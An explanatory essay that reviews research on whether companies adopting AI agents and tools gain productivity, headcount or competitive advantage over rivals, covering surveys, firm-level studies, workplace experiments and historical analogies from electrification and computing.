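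Most of this research covers AI of any kind, including chatbots and older prediction software, because few companies relied on AI workers when researchers collected the data. AI workers have improved a lot since then, so the figures probably understate what a company could gain today.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Well-run companies tend to adopt new technology sooner, and they would probably have grown faster than other companies even without it. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the yearly growth of any firm that uses it. Of 100 well-run firms that would grow 8 percent a year without AI, 80 adopt it. Of 100 badly run firms that would grow 2 percent, 20 adopt it. The adopters then grow 7.8 percent on average and the other firms 3.2 percent, so the gap is 4.6 points even though AI added only one point to each adopter's growth.

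| | Adopters | Their growth | Non-adopters | Their growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 80 | 9% | 20 | 8% |
| Badly run firms | 20 | 3% | 80 | 2% |
| All firms | 100 | 7.8% | 100 | 3.2% |

Anyone who compared the two averages would credit AI with 4.6 points of growth, although it added only one.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payments for AI through Ramp with employment records at 21,559 American firms. The firms that went on to spend the most on AI per employee had typically already grown their workforce by 8.9 percent in the year before they adopted it, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted it.

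The researchers then measured the change in headcount over the two years after adoption. Light spenders gained about 6.5 percent relative to firms that never adopted AI, but lost 0.6 percent relative to firms that adopted it later, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The apparent benefit for light spenders therefore came from the choice of comparison group.

Differences between the companies that adopt AI and those that don't can also hide a real gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that large American companies with deeper AI adoption don't consistently earn more revenue per employee. One possible reason is that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff find AI more attractive.

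### How much have adopters gained?

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026, just before Altman made his claims. In the survey, 89 percent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29 percent. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with Americans expecting about 2.25 percent.

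Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives at around the same time for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives' answers about revenue and staffing implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent in 2025. But when asked directly about output per worker, executives put the gain at 1.8 percent, according to *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the research.

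The researchers think the gap probably exists because extra revenue arrives late and better quality doesn't immediately increase sales. Executives may also be too optimistic, as the developers in METR's study were when AI slowed them down.

A more recent survey suggests that AI use was still limited in the spring. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* describes a May survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which businesses reported gains in efficiency and output. But about a third said that only a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another third were mostly still testing it.

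Studies that don't rely on executives' own estimates find larger productivity gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. It estimates that AI raised labour productivity (output per worker) by 4 percent on average without reducing employment.

To deal with the selection problem, the researchers assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* quotes them as saying they matched firms on features such as sector, size and investment. This removes much of the bias, because an unusually good manager in Milan can't affect how many American furniture makers use AI. But if similar firms on both continents were also buying better machines, the estimated benefit of AI would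 include some of the benefit of those machines.

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, also found gains in productivity and profitability among Italian firms with at least 50 employees. Adopters hired more office staff and employed fewer manual workers, with no detectable change in total employment. But the survey question listed cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of these gains may come from robots.

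Even a 4 percent productivity gain can matter a lot to a business with thin margins. Suppose the furniture maker spends 30 percent of its revenue on staff and keeps 5 percent as profit. If each worker produces 4 percent more, the company can make the same amount of furniture with 3.8 percent less labour. That saves about 1.2 percent of revenue and raises profit by nearly a quarter. This would put a rival without AI at a noticeable disadvantage, but would be unlikely to drive it out of business.

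The largest estimate in these studies of ordinary firms comes from Kharazian and colleagues, who found that the heaviest third of AI spenders had 10.2 percent more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. These heavy spenders spent an average of about $34 per employee per month on AI when they started, compared with less than $3 for light spenders.

That is weak evidence for AI workers. A budget of $34 per employee doesn't buy much agent time, and a larger workforce doesn't necessarily mean a larger profit. New funding could also plausibly explain the hiring. A start-up that has just raised $10 million will probably buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months, even if the tools do nothing. Among adopters, 34 percent had venture-capital backing, compared with 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted AI. Comparing early with later adopters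 controls for differences between firms that stay constant over time, but not for new funding that arrives just as a firm adopts AI.

*What will our kids do?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 1,000 executives told Morgan Stanley that AI had cut their workforces by a net 4 percent in a year. Yotzov and colleagues found almost no effect, but the results may differ because Morgan Stanley covered only the sectors where AI is most advanced. A smaller workforce could mean an efficient company or a struggling one, so this figure doesn't show whether adopters are ahead either.

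### Experiments with AI at work

Experiments avoid the selection problem because chance decides who uses AI. One of the closest tests of an AI worker took place at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers and about 680,000 chats. Some workers handled harder chats themselves and supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems. They took over if the agent got stuck or the customer became annoyed. The other workers handled all their chats without the agent.

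The agent made chats shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat it handled. A person could usually step in without loss of quality when the agent ran into a technical problem, but tended to send fewer messages and try less hard to solve the problem when the customer was already angry. Pay may have contributed, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus for the harder chats but apparently not for those the agent could handle.

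The workers also had more attention for the harder chats. Across all chats, service got faster and quality hardly changed. The gain was modest, but the agent was suitable for fewer than 10 percent of chats and ran on 2024 technology. A current agent could surely handle more. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

Results were better in other jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract of the paper also reports 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent higher retention after 30 days, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates.

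The AI interviews still created work for people. Recruiters took about twice as long to review them, and technical problems disrupted roughly 7 percent of the interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at an online retailer with millions of users and products. AI increased sales in most of the processes tested. The effects ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on how much AI improved on what the retailer already did. A company can therefore gain a lot from the technology in one department and see no detectable gain in another.

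These experiments establish that AI can improve a particular process. They say less about competition, because each took place inside a single company.

### Do the gains last?

A one-off gain matters much less than a lead that keeps growing. Suppose the furniture maker becomes 4 percent more productive and its rival makes the same improvement two years later. The rival misses out on 4 percent of its output in each of those years, or about one month's output in total, and then catches up. If the furniture maker instead pulled ahead by another 4 percent every year, it would lead by 22 percent after five years.

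Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the productivity gains from AI were mostly one-off. On average, they were small, took time to appear and soon faded. The gains were larger and more persistent in firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security, and in firms that used technology to automate workflows. This is encouraging for a company with an AI worker in its accounts department, though Irish firms in those years mostly used much simpler tools.

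Kharazian and colleagues found the opposite pattern among heavy spenders. These firms' headcount was hardly different in the month they adopted AI, but was about 7 percent higher after six months and 32 percent higher after 18. The researchers suggest that firms take time to learn where AI is useful. New funding could also produce a gap that widens for a year or two, because start-ups don't hire everyone at once.

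McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied industrial AI at American manufacturers, using data collected for 2017 and 2021, and found that adopters' performance followed a "J-curve", falling at first and rising later. In the short run, adopters had more half-finished goods in their factories, bought more robots, employed fewer people and became less productive and profitable. Older companies suffered most. A company that gives up during the fall goes through the disruption without getting the later gains.

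Prices will also determine who keeps the gains. Ropele and Tagliabracci found that Italian firms using AI planned smaller price increases than other firms. Smaller increases would pass some of the gains to customers and put pressure on slower rivals, so an adopter can hurt its competitors without becoming much richer itself.

### What electricity and computers suggest

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. This saved some energy but didn't change how people worked.

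The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build factories on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the others. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882, but electricity made its big contribution to American manufacturing in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

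In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later studied 527 large American companies and found that computers contributed up to five times as much to growth over five to seven years as over one. They argued that the gains took time because companies first had to change how they worked. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze and colleagues find that the productivity gains from AI are still substantially smaller than those computers brought in the late 1990s.

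This history is almost as good an argument for waiting as for starting early, though people often use it to argue for the latter. An owner who put an electric motor on the old shafts in 1900 gained little from a 20-year head start, while one who built a new factory in the 1920s could use a layout that others had spent those 20 years working out. The gains came from reorganising the factory, and the early buyers of electricity weren't always the first to do that.

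AI should also spread faster than electricity did, because companies mostly rent it. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, running costs such as subscriptions and training made up 65 percent of small firms' AI spending and 54 percent of large firms'. The typical small firm expected to spend $12,500 in 2026. Late adopters don't have to rebuild factories, although they still have to change their procedures.

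The European study attributes the 4 percent gain to more capital per worker, but the American executives' answers suggest that the typical firm has invested little capital in AI. The difference may come from older kinds of AI, which companies were more likely to buy along with machines and data systems. If so, a firm that rents an agent may gain less than 4 percent, or gain as much for less money.

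### Is it better to hurry or to wait?

A company that starts now learns where its agent makes mistakes sooner than rivals that wait. In a year, the furniture maker would process 24,000 invoices, learn from every correction, and have written rules and a set of test invoices. When a better model comes out, it could run the model on those invoices and know within a day whether to switch. A rival with no tests would first have to find out how its clerks handle invoices.

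The early adopter's accumulated data is a smaller advantage than it seems, because the rival also has thousands of old invoices. The rival lacks the record of the agent's errors, but many of those errors will disappear with the next model.

Companies that wait get better products. OpenAI's September model took about half as long as its predecessor on a set of long computer tasks, and a late adopter gets such improvements without paying for the weaker versions. Prices may fall too, although some heavy subscribers already pay so little that theirs could rise. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, adds that a company that commits to one AI supplier too early may be stuck with the wrong one six months or a year later.

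Whether early adoption helps depends heavily on a company's size. An AI worker would save the furniture maker 200 hours a month after 300 hours of setup. If better tools halve the setup time next year, waiting until then would save the furniture maker 150 hours of setup, but it would miss out on 2,400 hours of saved work. The dental practice would save the same 150 hours and miss out on only 36. So the furniture maker should adopt now and the dental practice should wait, even if they agree about everything AI can do.

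The furniture maker should probably try even if it expects to fail. A failed attempt takes 300 hours, so a one-in-eight chance of saving 2,400 hours is enough to break even in the first year. But this only counts staff time. If the agent might pay a fraudster or insult a customer, the company needs better odds, or a trial in which the agent can't do much harm.

How much latecomers suffer also depends on whether they can copy what early adopters learned. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested this in *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business skills.

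Start-ups that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than those that didn't, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. All the start-ups had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them.

The typical start-up probably gained less than the average, since the largest gains went to the top tenth. For example, if 90 start-ups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $10,000 each, the average is $1,900. If the case studies then raise the top ten's earnings to $27,100 each and do nothing for the rest, the average still rises 1.9-fold.

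This experiment partly supports Altman, because companies with the same technology had very different results. But the difference came from knowledge in case studies, which late adopters can also read. Large companies would find it harder to apply that knowledge than start-ups, which have few old procedures to replace. Even so, the experiment is the strongest evidence that a company can catch up cheaply, and it suggests that knowing how to reorganise matters more than buying AI first.

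### Small firms and "full AI companies"

At the Cisco summit, Altman said of AI workers that "the upper limit, I think, is full AI companies," according to PYMNTS. A month later, at a Morgan Stanley conference, he said he could imagine one or five people running a company within the next few years, Lichtenberg reports. By August he was predicting "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses". *We are about to see the greatest boom* (Kelly, 2026) links this prediction to AI lowering the financial and technical barriers.

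The start-up experiment supports the part about barriers. Start-ups that saw the case studies wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the others, and their demand for workers didn't change even though they grew faster. One start-up with no technical staff built a system that sorted tenders, checked them against the rules and priced bids, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme. Another, a field services company, replaced the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI programs.

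Established small firms seem to gain less. The European study found that medium and large firms benefited most. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the answers of large American firms implied a productivity gain of 2.41 percent in 2026, compared with 1.62 percent for small ones. Yet the heavy AI spenders in the Ramp data averaged only 27 employees, and older manufacturers suffered most from industrial AI. Being new may therefore help more than being small, because a new company can design its work around agents instead of fitting them into existing work.

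Axios reports that Americans filed more than 3 million business applications in the first half of 2026, the most for any January-to-June period since the Census Bureau data began in 2005. Many applicants never hire anyone or even open, but Yotzov and colleagues note that the projected number of new businesses with employees has also risen further since early 2025.

This boom began during the COVID pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, so AI didn't start it, but AI may be keeping it going. To find out, researchers would need to know whether new businesses have increased most in the industries where AI helps most. Altman also gains from encouraging people to start companies, since OpenAI sells the new model that he told Axios gives each of them "genius-level employees".

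There is no good measure yet of how many substantial companies run on AI with only a handful of people. Before ChatGPT came out, the United States already had more than 25 million businesses without employees, mostly self-employed people such as hairdressers and consultants, so another million would be weak evidence of AI's effect. A better measure would be the number of firms with fewer than five people and more than, say, $5 million in revenue. Buteau's *The rise of the AI native firm* summarises research by Kim and Koning on start-ups built around AI, which have fewer layers of management than ordinary ones but are still far from having no staff.

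Researchers have started to test fully automated companies in simulations. In *MiniCorp* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol run a company in an artificial market. Each week they read the company's data, send each other messages and make proposals for the chief executive to review. Approved proposals take effect the following week, so the agents can't change a decision after seeing its result. Customers in the simulation are price-sensitive, buying roughly 3% less when the price rises by 1%.

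Most of the agents' work came from earlier tasks or from other agents, as it does in an ordinary office. A simulation like this can show whether agents coordinate well, but not whether they would make money, because real customers complain, sue and change their minds for reasons that nobody programmed into the simulation.

Altman's forecast of a small-business boom is also hard to reconcile with his warning to late adopters. A company founded in 2027 will be among the last to adopt AI, yet he expects companies like it to thrive. If they do, a head start can't matter very much. The two predictions are more consistent if the disadvantage comes from old procedures, which is close to what he said at the Cisco summit about companies "not set up" for AI co-workers. An established company might then wait a year without much harm if it uses the time to write down its rules and sort out its permissions.

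### Where adopters have an advantage

Companies that spend heavily on AI have the clearest advantage in software, internet and media. Kharazian and colleagues compared heavy spenders in each industry with similar firms that had not yet adopted AI.

| Industry | Difference in headcount | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (software, internet, media) | +13.4% | Yes |
| Professional and technical services | +7.1% | No |
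| Health, education and public services | +5.3% | No |
| Industry, trade and logistics | −0.5% | No |
| Consumer, administrative, property and other services | −1.2% | No |
| Finance and insurance | −3.0% | No |

Outside the information industry, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a moderate gain or a moderate loss. Headcount is also a poor guide to whether financial companies are pulling ahead, because a bank that needs fewer people for the same work may be doing better even as it shrinks. The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported productivity gains above 2 percent, among the largest in the survey, but they also expected AI to reduce jobs in the industry.

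British executives give a similar ranking. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, information and communications firms reported a productivity gain of 0.8 percent over three years, and professional and scientific firms 0.5 percent. Executives in construction, hotels and restaurants expected much smaller gains than others over the next three years, probably because AI agents can't do physical work such as laying bricks or clearing tables.

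Experiments give the strongest support for using AI in job interviews and some kinds of online selling. Customer service got faster but its ratings fell, though a better agent might avoid that. The evidence for accounts work is only indirect, and comes from lasting gains among Irish firms that used AI for administration. In logistics, health care and most manufacturing, researchers have yet to find good evidence that companies with AI workers are pulling ahead of the others.
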